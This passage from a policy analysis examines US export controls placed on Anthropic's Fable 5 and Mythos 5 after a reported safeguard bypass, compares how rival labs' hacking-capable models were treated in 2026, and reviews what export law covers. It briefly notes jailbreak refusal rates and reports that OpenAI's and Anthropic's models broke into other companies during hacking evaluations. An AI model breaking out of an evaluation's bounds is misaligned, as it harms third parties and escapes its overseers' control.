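Whether a lab could meet such a rule depends on how far a bypass has to go to break it. If the bypass has to unlock Mythos-level abilities, the public evidence does not show that Fable 5 broke the rule. If any bypass counts, Fable 5 broke it, and so will every later model of that ability, whoever makes it, because nobody can build safeguards without narrow holes. Under that reading, a narrower version of Anthropic's conclusion holds. Labs could still release weaker models and offer stronger ones to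 vetted customers, but no lab could sell the strongest hacking models to the public.

Anthropic's argument works only for people who find that result unacceptable. Someone who thinks the public should not have such a model, even with filters, can accept the result and remain consistent, as long as the next lab to reach that level is held to the same standard. Moussouris, who thinks the restrictions hurt defenders and do nothing to slow attackers, expected other models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

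The fear of diversion also has some basis. Mayer Brown concluded that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record, but said it knew of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The dispute over the Korean company is specific to Anthropic and could justify closer control of its partner list, but it has no bearing on Fable 5's ordinary subscribers.

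### Whether refusing to cooperate can count

The rest of the government's case concerns Anthropic's conduct. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic's side disputes that account. Amodei joined three calls with senior officials that day and argued that they had misunderstood the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Fable 5 stayed online until the letter arrived, whichever account is right.

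Sacks described the request as a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce a fix that the department accepted, so it could comply within the 90 minutes it says it was given only by withdrawing the model. Some of the order's critics think it should have. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, wrote that the jailbreak was no jailbreak at all, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. In his view, the White House needs the power to demand this for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it says there is an emergency. This is a reasonable rule for the first day or two, but it can't support an order that lasts until further notice, because after those first days officials have had time to check whether they were right.

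A developer's response can belong in a neutral standard if the standard ties it to the risk. If two labs' models have the same serious hole and only one lab closes it, the two cases are no longer alike. Officials could write a rule, without naming anyone, that requires a developer to close a bypass or restrict access within a stated time after receiving evidence that the bypass opens up abilities above a stated level. On June 12 there was no stated level, and the deadline was far too short for a repair. Anthropic said the only evidence it had received from the government was verbal. Without a rule like this, "did not cooperate" meant that the company disagreed with officials about how serious the jailbreak was, and on the evidence that has since come out, Anthropic was closer to the truth.

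A standard that considers cooperation would also have to consider what the company did before the launch. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5 for testing and had told it several times about the June 9 release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object. Kessler warned in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June executive order, S&P Global reported. Anthropic seems to have followed much of that route and was shut down anyway. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. With such standards, the next lab would know what cooperation requires before officials accuse it of refusing.

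Labs also have to receive the same requests before anyone can compare their answers. Politico's source said that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had been responding to a government request for feedback on the new model. Herrera and Nolan found that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the same call that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. The next day officials asked Anthropic to take its model down.

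## How Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others were treated from June to December 2026

Within days of the June letter, journalists reported that the government had no plans to place similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking ability. By early December, no other developer had reported receiving such a letter. But two weeks after the June letter, White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. In the autumn, OpenAI and Google released models that were better at hacking than the one OpenAI had been asked to hold back, and neither company reported any government condition on the release.

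| Developer and model | Tested hacking ability | What the government used | Who could use it meanwhile | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Anthropic's strongest | Licence requirement, by letter | Nobody, then over 100 US institutions from June 26 | 18 days | Commitments to the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Same model as Mythos 5, with filters | Same letter | Nobody | 18 days | Same commitments and a new filter |
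| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Level with Anthropic's April model on one test | Request from two White House offices | About 20 partners | 13 days | Government tests and undisclosed changes |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | No comparable public score | None on record | Governments and partners Google chose | No end date given at launch | Not known |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | First model OpenAI rated at its highest hacking level | Voluntary review, no condition on record | Selected organisations | Days | OpenAI's own schedule |
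| Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Ahead of GPT-6 Astra in Google's tests | None on record | Cyber defenders Google chose | 13 days | Google's decision |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Successor to GPT-6 Astra | None on record | No government limit on record | None on record | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 behind Carbon in Google's tests | Nothing new on record, but the June commitments cover future models | No government limit on record | None on record | Not applicable |
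| Moonshot AI (China), Kimi K2.7 | Found the flaws in Amazon's test | None | Anyone | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The lack of a public record doesn't prove that officials asked for nothing. Is-informed letters are private, and the White House has kept its testing framework secret. A letter as broad as Anthropic's would be hard to hide because the model would disappear from the market, but a narrower one might never become public.

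### Comparing hacking ability

Nobody has published a test that covers all of these models under the same conditions. OpenAI and Google publish their own scores, often measured with the safeguards switched off, and each chooses which tests to show. A gap of a few points between two labs' models therefore proves little.

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to being a neutral examiner, because it runs different labs' models through the same simulated attacks. In the spring it found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of its end-to-end attack simulations, making it the second model to do so after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

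Models from the same lab are easier to compare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 on the same 20 serious, recently disclosed software flaws. Astra managed to run its own code on the target much more often, using far less text. It had the fuller access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders, so the scores do not describe the version the public uses. Even so, Astra was almost certainly better at hacking than GPT-5.6, the model officials had asked OpenAI to hold back in June.

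### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an ordinary public launch for GPT-5.6, whose three versions are Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to release it only to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said, "This is what's happening with models of that caliber". Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that week and wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

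OpenAI's own results support the comparison only with Mythos Preview, the April version of Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI did not compare Sol with Mythos 5. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

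*OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit, reports that about 20 partners could use GPT-5.6 from June 26. Bloomberg wrote that the government had approved the partners' names, while OpenAI said only that it had shared them. According to Kundu (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release*, Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, but the criteria were unclear.

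OpenAI also held back Terra, which it described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model that was already public. That comparison was about everyday work rather than hacking, and OpenAI said Terra's hacking scores had improved too. Still, officials have not explained why a limit based on "Mythos-like" ability had to cover the cheaper versions.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that before the limit ended, CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source said the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the idea of clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted". However, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Altman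 would not say what the changes were. The public knows roughly what Anthropic promised in return for its models but nothing about what OpenAI changed, so it cannot tell whether officials asked the same of both.

On June 26, both Anthropic and OpenAI could give their best hacking models only to organisations known to the government, though Anthropic's list was about five times longer. But Anthropic had withdrawn a product that customers were already using, whereas OpenAI had only delayed one. Anthropic also faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed, while OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law.

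The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic, so the request was voluntary in name only. OpenAI gave a commercial reason for cooperating, calling the preview the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic withdrew its models. So the letter can't be the only reason OpenAI cooperated, though it must have made refusing look riskier.

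On the day of the preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. A lab that wanted to release a model as strong as Mythos to the public could not look up what would satisfy officials, and by the essay's account, officials could not have told it.

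### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

By the time OpenAI's next model was ready, the administration had a framework for evaluating AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4. Officials decided to show the framework only to participating companies. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

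GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI reported that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected it had seen some of the answers in training, so the company built a newer test from recent flaws.

Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." OpenAI launched the model on September 3 for selected organisations and promised it to paying customers and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It had already delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen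 safeguards, and it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI presented both steps as its own decisions under its safety rules.

Officials had asked OpenAI to hold back a model below its Critical level but are not known to have asked the same for one above it. One possible explanation is better safeguards. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that the review took place before launch, so officials had no need to ask for a delay afterwards. The government has not explained the difference.

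Astra also closely resembles the product that officials shut down in June. OpenAI offered the public a filtered version of a very strong hacking model and gave vetted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main known difference is that an outside company had reported a bypass of Fable 5. Someone will probably report one for Astra too, since 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests got past the model's refusals. OpenAI's separate filters may well have caught most of those, but Anthropic also relied on filters.

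OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. There is no public record of a government request, letter or condition for that model.

Officials also had a reason to act over the summer that was unrelated to jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a hacking evaluation, and Anthropic later confirmed three such break-ins by its own models. Officials did not impose export controls on either company afterward. This at least treated the two companies alike, and a licence requirement for foreign customers would not have prevented an accident inside a lab. But it suggests that officials were using export controls to prevent misuse by outsiders, not to restrict dangerous models in general.

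### Google's limits on its own models

Google restricted its strongest hacking models without any publicly known request to do so. It gave the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and repairing flaws, and announced on July 21 that the model would be available only to governments and trusted partners. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), Google did not publish its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release.

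Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, on October 28. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that in Google's tests it scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Google first offered the model only to selected cyber defenders, saying it wanted to gather feedback and improve the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). It opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

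Google takes part in the government's voluntary testing programme, according to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026). Neither Google nor the government has disclosed whether officials tested Carbon or had any say in its delay.

The limited releases of Carbon and GPT-5.6 each lasted 13 days. Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Google launched the previous model in the line, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30 and widened access on October 13, also 13 days later. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has described a fixed waiting period and Astra seems to have reached paying customers sooner. But if the secret framework does contain a fixed waiting period, that would be good evidence that officials had begun to treat labs alike.

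### Later Claude models

Anthropic also kept releasing models. By late October, Google was comparing Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 followed. Neither Anthropic nor the government has announced a condition on any of these Claude models. Officials had several chances after June to use export controls to keep Anthropic out of the market and took none, which is the best evidence against the idea that the letter was the start of a campaign to do so.

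But Anthropic released those models under a threat that its rivals did not face in writing, because Lutnick could still bring back the licence requirement. The voluntary White House Accord of September did not remove that difference. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had described such controls as a way to rein in labs generally. Michael also ruled out Anthropic's return as a Pentagon supplier.

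### Developers that officials left alone

Meta's case helps test the claim that Anthropic's attitude led to the letter. In June, Meta was the only large American developer not giving the government early access to its models, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, and officials were urging it to join. Anthropic was giving them access, so Meta would have been the more obvious target if refusing to cooperate were enough. But Meta's models were also weaker. In October, its Muse Wonder Full scored 50 on a general index of AI ability, compared with 59 for Carbon and 34 for xAI's Grok 4.7. Officials could leave Meta and xAI alone under any rule based on a high level of hacking ability, so their treatment fits an ability test better than a cooperation test.

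Chinese open-weight models faced no control because American export law does not reach published models. Even a control meant to keep models from foreign military intelligence could hardly stop Chinese officers from downloading a public Chinese model. Leaving these models out therefore isn't unfair to Anthropic, but their availability weakens the case for restricting an American model that is no more capable. Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's test, and a later Kimi model scored 46 on the October index, above Grok.

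### What would show singling out

Officials have publicly explained the largest differences, though mostly through anonymous sources. They say they restricted Anthropic because someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability and the company would not act quickly enough. They approached OpenAI because GPT-5.6 was in the same class, and OpenAI agreed to wait. Anthropic's receiving a letter and OpenAI a request may also reflect who was acting. The two White House offices that approached OpenAI have no power to require a licence, so they could only ask. Lutnick had that power and was talking to Altman himself, but he had little reason to use it once OpenAI had agreed to a short list of partners.

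These reasons are consistent with the rule an official described to Axios in June, that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. GPT-5.6 and Astra both did. But the rule doesn't determine what happens to a model afterwards, and the results ranged from a worldwide shutdown to a public launch with no known conditions. Officials have not explained why they left GPT-5.5 alone despite its universal jailbreak, or how they chose the organisations on either company's list.

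The government already holds some of this evidence. CAISI tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so its results could show whether GPT-5.6 had the same weakness when officials agreed to its release. The Commerce Department could disclose whether it sent any other developer a letter, as the members of Congress asked in June, and OpenAI could disclose its "many changes". If those changes resemble Anthropic's commitments, and the framework sets the same ability threshold for every lab, the June letter will look like a clumsy first attempt to apply a common standard.

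The case that Anthropic was singled out would be much stronger if officials received a report about Astra or Carbon as serious as Amazon's and did nothing. If the lab agreed to fix the flaw, officials would have a fair reason not to send a letter. If it called the report minor and kept selling the model, as Anthropic did on June 12, they would have to restrict that model too or explain what made Anthropic different.

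## What export law can reach: weights, remote access and published models

Even if officials wanted to hold every lab to one standard, they could restrict only what export law covers. BIS can require a licence when someone exports, re-exports or transfers an item under its jurisdiction. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists these items, which include everything in the United States, American products anywhere, and some foreign products made with American parts or know-how. These items need no licence until BIS imposes a requirement, as it did in June.

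The June letter named the items only as Anthropic's two models. That could mean the weights, the online service, the answers users receive or the know-how behind the system, and export law applies differently to each. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observed that the regulations address sending someone a file but fit awkwardly with a model that responds to prompts in real time. Which item is controlled matters for consistency because some developers publish their models while others offer only remote access.

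### Weights and know-how

Weights fit export law best. *Technology Definitions*, in which the Pentagon agency DTSA reproduces the EAR's wording, lists blueprints, formulae and "models" among the forms that "technology" can take. Mayer Brown traced that use of "models" back to at least 1996, so the word alone doesn't establish that AI models are covered. But if Anthropic sent its weights to a customer in Berlin, an item would leave the country, which is an export in the ordinary sense. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a 2025 control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration soon stopped enforcing it.

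A control on weights can also apply to a lab's foreign staff inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. This is not certain, because the rule covers technology and source code (the instructions programmers write) but not object code (the version a computer runs). A lawyer might compare weights to object code, since nobody can read them as instructions. But BIS classed weights as technology in its 2025 control, and according to Harvard Law Review, access to them is probably a release of technology.

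Rozenshtein warned that controlling only the weights would miss ordinary users and might shut out researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. Lutnick's June letter at first made no such exemption.

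The know-how behind a model also fits the law well. The regulations list oral exchange of technology as a form of release, which covers a researcher explaining a secret training method to a foreign colleague. A control on know-how would treat open and closed labs alike, since a lab can publish its weights and keep its methods secret. But it would not address the risk officials described in June, because Fable 5's subscribers never received any of Anthropic's methods.

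### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter depended on treating use of a model as an export of it. Under the regulations, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when the two exchange either in speech or writing. A Fable 5 subscriber never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS set out the current definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained then that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one.

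For customers abroad, the department could rely on the other part of the definition, which covers actual transmission out of the country, but Anthropic transmits the answer and keeps the model. BIS draws a similar line for encrypted files. A company can store unclassified technology on a foreign server without this counting as an export if it uses strong end-to-end encryption and avoids certain countries. The ability to access the encrypted version does not count as a release.

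BIS applied the same thinking to cloud computing in three advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under them, a foreign customer who uses software on a remote server has not received an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Mayer Brown reported at the end of June 2026 that companies had widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. A lab that checked the government's position on June 11 would have concluded that it needed no licence to sell access to foreigners.

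The same reading lets Chinese companies rent advanced American chips that they could not import. In October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned about this and was still considering a response, which National Law Review reads as an admission that the agency's chip rules did not cover rented computing power. This makes the June theory harder to apply evenly, because if using a model remotely exports the model, using a chip remotely would seem to export the chip. Yet Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), published a month after the June controls ended, still described remote access to chips as generally uncontrolled.

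Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue from distillation, in which a rival trains its own system on a model's answers and obtains much of the model's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The journal responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, though slowly and with difficulty, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. That response is good for an ordinary subscriber but weaker for a customer who extracts answers in bulk to reproduce the technology. However, a control based on the distillation argument would cover bulk extraction from any lab's model, but not a programmer in Toronto who asks ten questions a day.

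Government lawyers could also cite a December 2024 rule on software keys, the codes that let a customer run a program. BIS controls a key at the same level as the program it unlocks, and a subscriber's login to Fable 5 works similarly. However, the rule covers keys together with the export of the software itself, so it seems to have been written for customers who hold a copy of the program, and Fable 5's subscribers never had one.

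The simplest reply is that Congress lets the department control exports to keep dangerous abilities away from hostile states, and a hostile state that can use a model at will has little need of the weights. That is a sound reason to want power over remote use, but it doesn't settle whether Congress has already granted it. The regulations and the three opinions suggest that BIS itself had long thought its rules did not cover remote use.

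### Whether a single answer is an export

Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations already cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks. Instructions for building or using those tools could count as information necessary for their development or use, and Anthropic plainly does release the model's answers to whoever asks. He called the legal framework for the June control at least "facially plausible", in contrast to the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

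This theory avoids the problem of whether the user ever received the model, but it fits Lutnick's letter badly. He imposed a requirement on the models and did not identify any answers or, as Mayer Brown noted, any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet asked for are at most potential access. The law also excludes published information, so it cannot reach part of the danger. Some of the flaws in Amazon's test were already public, so an answer that merely restated them would probably not have been controlled technology, though new code for exploiting them might have been.

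A control on answers would treat closed labs more evenly than the other options. If GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 gave a foreign user the same controlled instructions, OpenAI and Anthropic would have exported the same thing, even if one model was better at hacking overall. But the control would not cover a foreign user who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, because no American company sends that user an answer.

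It would also be a weak basis for a complete ban. Rozenshtein thinks the case for blocking all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. If they stop nearly every dangerous answer, the department would be blocking millions of harmless answers to prevent a few exports. Officials would have to show that the filters were too weak for a narrower restriction to work, and the two sides disagreed about that.

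### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, and neither removes the doubt about access. The military-intelligence section of the EAR refers to "specific exports" and lists countries of concern, including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those under the strictest American embargoes. The letter, however, covered every foreign person.

The department can answer that the section applies to those countries' military-intelligence services "wherever located". A Chinese officer could open an account from Singapore under a false name, and Anthropic did not reliably know its users' nationalities or employers, so on that view every foreign account carried some risk. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the word "specific" almost meaningless, and it applies equally to any lab that sells subscriptions without checking passports.

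Other parts of the section also suit a consumer product poorly. It defines a military-intelligence end use as work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of an army's intelligence branch. Hacking into a network does not obviously qualify, though BIS could rely on who the user is instead. The section also requires BIS to review licence applications with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for sales to Russian military intelligence, but applied literally to the June letter, it would have required BIS to presume denial even when a German hospital asked to use Fable 5.

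The interim-control power in ECRA supports a worldwide control better because it is not limited to particular countries. But ECRA gives the department authority over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so selling access must still count as one of these for the power to apply. The power is also hard to reconcile with a control on one developer. A risk of diversion can be specific to a company because of its partners or its security. But if the department decides that a kind of technology is essential to national security, a rival's model with the same abilities is the same kind of technology.

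Judging from the public arguments, the department has strong authority over weights and secret know-how, a plausible claim to authority over some model answers, and a weak claim to authority over ordinary remote use. The June control depended on its authority over remote use.

BIS can restrict Americans' support for certain military-intelligence users without finding an export. It made clear in a 2021 rule that these limits apply even when the items involved fall outside the EAR. Because the limits cover Americans' conduct, they could apply both to a lab that sells a Russian intelligence unit access to a closed model and to an American engineer who helps the same unit set up a free one. They do not depend on how a developer distributes its models, but they could not justify cutting off the general public.

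### Published models and models made abroad

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website counts as making it available. BIS therefore cannot control a model's weights once the developer posts them for anyone to download, however capable the model is. A researcher in Shanghai can then download an American model without anyone needing a licence.

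Harvard Law Review suggested that Fable 5 might also have qualified for the exclusion. The rule lists subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the published information, and Fable 5 was open to the public. The argument probably fails, because subscribers could not pass on a model they had never received. But it still creates a problem for the department, because if using Fable 5 counts as receiving the model, Anthropic had already been giving it to the public for three days when the letter arrived.

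Models made abroad are mostly beyond BIS's reach because they are not American products. BIS can claim jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain enough controlled American content, or that come directly from certain American technology or equipment. The 2025 weights control included a version of this rule for models trained with advanced American chips, but it covered only closed models, and officials were not enforcing it. A copy of a Chinese model on a server in Virginia would normally come under BIS's jurisdiction, because everything in the United States does. If the Chinese lab has published the weights, however, the exclusion for published models applies to that copy too.

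### Three models of equal ability

Suppose three models score the same on every hacking test. One American lab sells access to its model but keeps the weights private, another American lab publishes its model's weights, and a Chinese lab does the same. The real market is not far from this. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and that Moonshot promised to publish its weights by July 27. CAISI, which usually finds a longer gap between Chinese and American models, judged another open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier.

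| Model | BIS's power over the weights | BIS's power over remote use today | Remote use if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, closed | Yes | Disputed, but BIS used it in June | Clear power over foreign users |
| American, open, before release | Yes | Disputed | Clear power over foreign users |
| American, open, after release | No | None over the model | Only through the chips that run it |
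| Chinese, open | No | None over the model | Only through the chips that run it |

BIS could send the first lab a letter at any time. The company might doubt that the letter was legal, but it would probably comply, as Anthropic did, because it could face criminal penalties. BIS can restrict the second lab only until it publishes its weights. Before then, BIS could forbid the lab to send them to anyone abroad, but it is less clear whether BIS could forbid the lab to post them for everyone. For encryption software, the regulations expressly treat posting a file where foreigners can download it as an export, unless the publisher takes precautions. The general definition of an export contains no such clause, so a court could conclude that BIS never meant to cover ordinary posting. The third lab can ignore BIS.

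The law is therefore strictest with the developer that has the most control over its model. The closed lab can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, while the open labs can do none of this for copies that other people hold. Khawam (2026) makes the same point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and adds that once developers publish their weights, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. An American lab could escape a control by publishing its weights. Anthropic is unlikely to give away its main product to avoid a licence, but a smaller lab with little subscription income might be more willing to.

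### What an amendment could change

The nearest change to the law is the Remote Access Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, five months before the June letter. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, BIS could act where use of an item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's location. This definition does not require the person and the item to be in different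 countries, so it might cover a French student in Boston who uses a server in Oregon.

Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. But the House bill lets BIS choose which items it covers, and *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the bill could also change how BIS understands its power over AI models. The Senate's version is narrower. MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* reports that it would restrict access to tools intended for offensive cyber operations, which might include a model like Mythos 5.

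At the end of July the Senate had not voted on the bill. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, though an earlier version introduced in 2024 had stalled in the Senate. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would be unlikely to vote to grant a power that already existed. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law.

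The act would settle the main legal doubt about the June letter, but it would also widen the gap between controls on closed and open models. BIS would gain clear authority over foreign use of closed models but none over published weights, because the act covers only items already within American jurisdiction. BIS could reach some use of open models indirectly, by restricting foreign customers' access to the American chips on which a cloud company runs them, but this would not affect users with enough hardware of their own.

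BIS could also narrow the gap by amending the exclusion for published software, which already has two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless it meets certain conditions, and so do computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A third exception could cover the weights of models above a stated level of ability, so that an American lab would need a licence before publishing them. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set that level through a holding category it uses for temporary controls. A milder condition might follow the encryption rules for downloads, which accept precautions such as screening out foreign government addresses and making each user acknowledge the export rules. Such screening would stop a careless user, but an intelligence service could easily get round it.

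Open-weight developers and their allies would object to a licence for publishing. One article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Another article there argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China. In September Lawfare reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had warned the government against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have money at stake, since open models sell chips and cloud services. They might also argue that publishing weights is speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) regards that question as unsettled.

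The strength of their case depends on what is already available. If a Chinese model of equal ability is free to download, requiring a licence for the American one would burden its developer and protect nobody. If an American lab is about to publish an ability that no free model has, the argument about Chinese competition is much weaker, and publishing is riskier than selling access because nobody can undo it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

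A successful amendment would put American open and closed labs on the same footing, but Chinese labs would remain outside the rules. BIS could extend its claim over models trained with American chips to cover open Chinese ones, but Moonshot has no obvious reason to apply for a licence, and the published copies would stay in circulation. American officials have more leverage over domestic companies that host Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions would make it harder for Americans to do business with the developer, but they would not stop a foreign army from using its copy of the model.

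Officials who want to treat the three labs alike therefore have little choice but to judge the closed model by the risk it adds, which shrinks as equally capable models become free to download.

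## What should trigger a control: computing power, ability, safeguards or added risk

Any licence rule for AI models needs a trigger, the measurable condition that makes a model subject to control. Officials could measure the computing power used to train a model, what it can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how much it adds to what attackers can already get for free. Each choice would catch a different set of labs, however fairly officials applied it.

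### Training compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already tried using computing power as a trigger. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS called this measure, known as training compute, a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored on servers around the world, and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier.

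BIS exempted open-weight models. It knew of none trained above the threshold, and it judged that their benefits to researchers and small firms outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal a model worse than one that could be downloaded. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, so the compute rule contained a rough test of added risk.

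The detailed wording of that exemption had a flaw. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. If officials put that figure at 3 × 10^26, an unusually efficient lab could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that beat every open model, and export the weights without a licence. A less efficient lab that used 4 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker model would need a licence.

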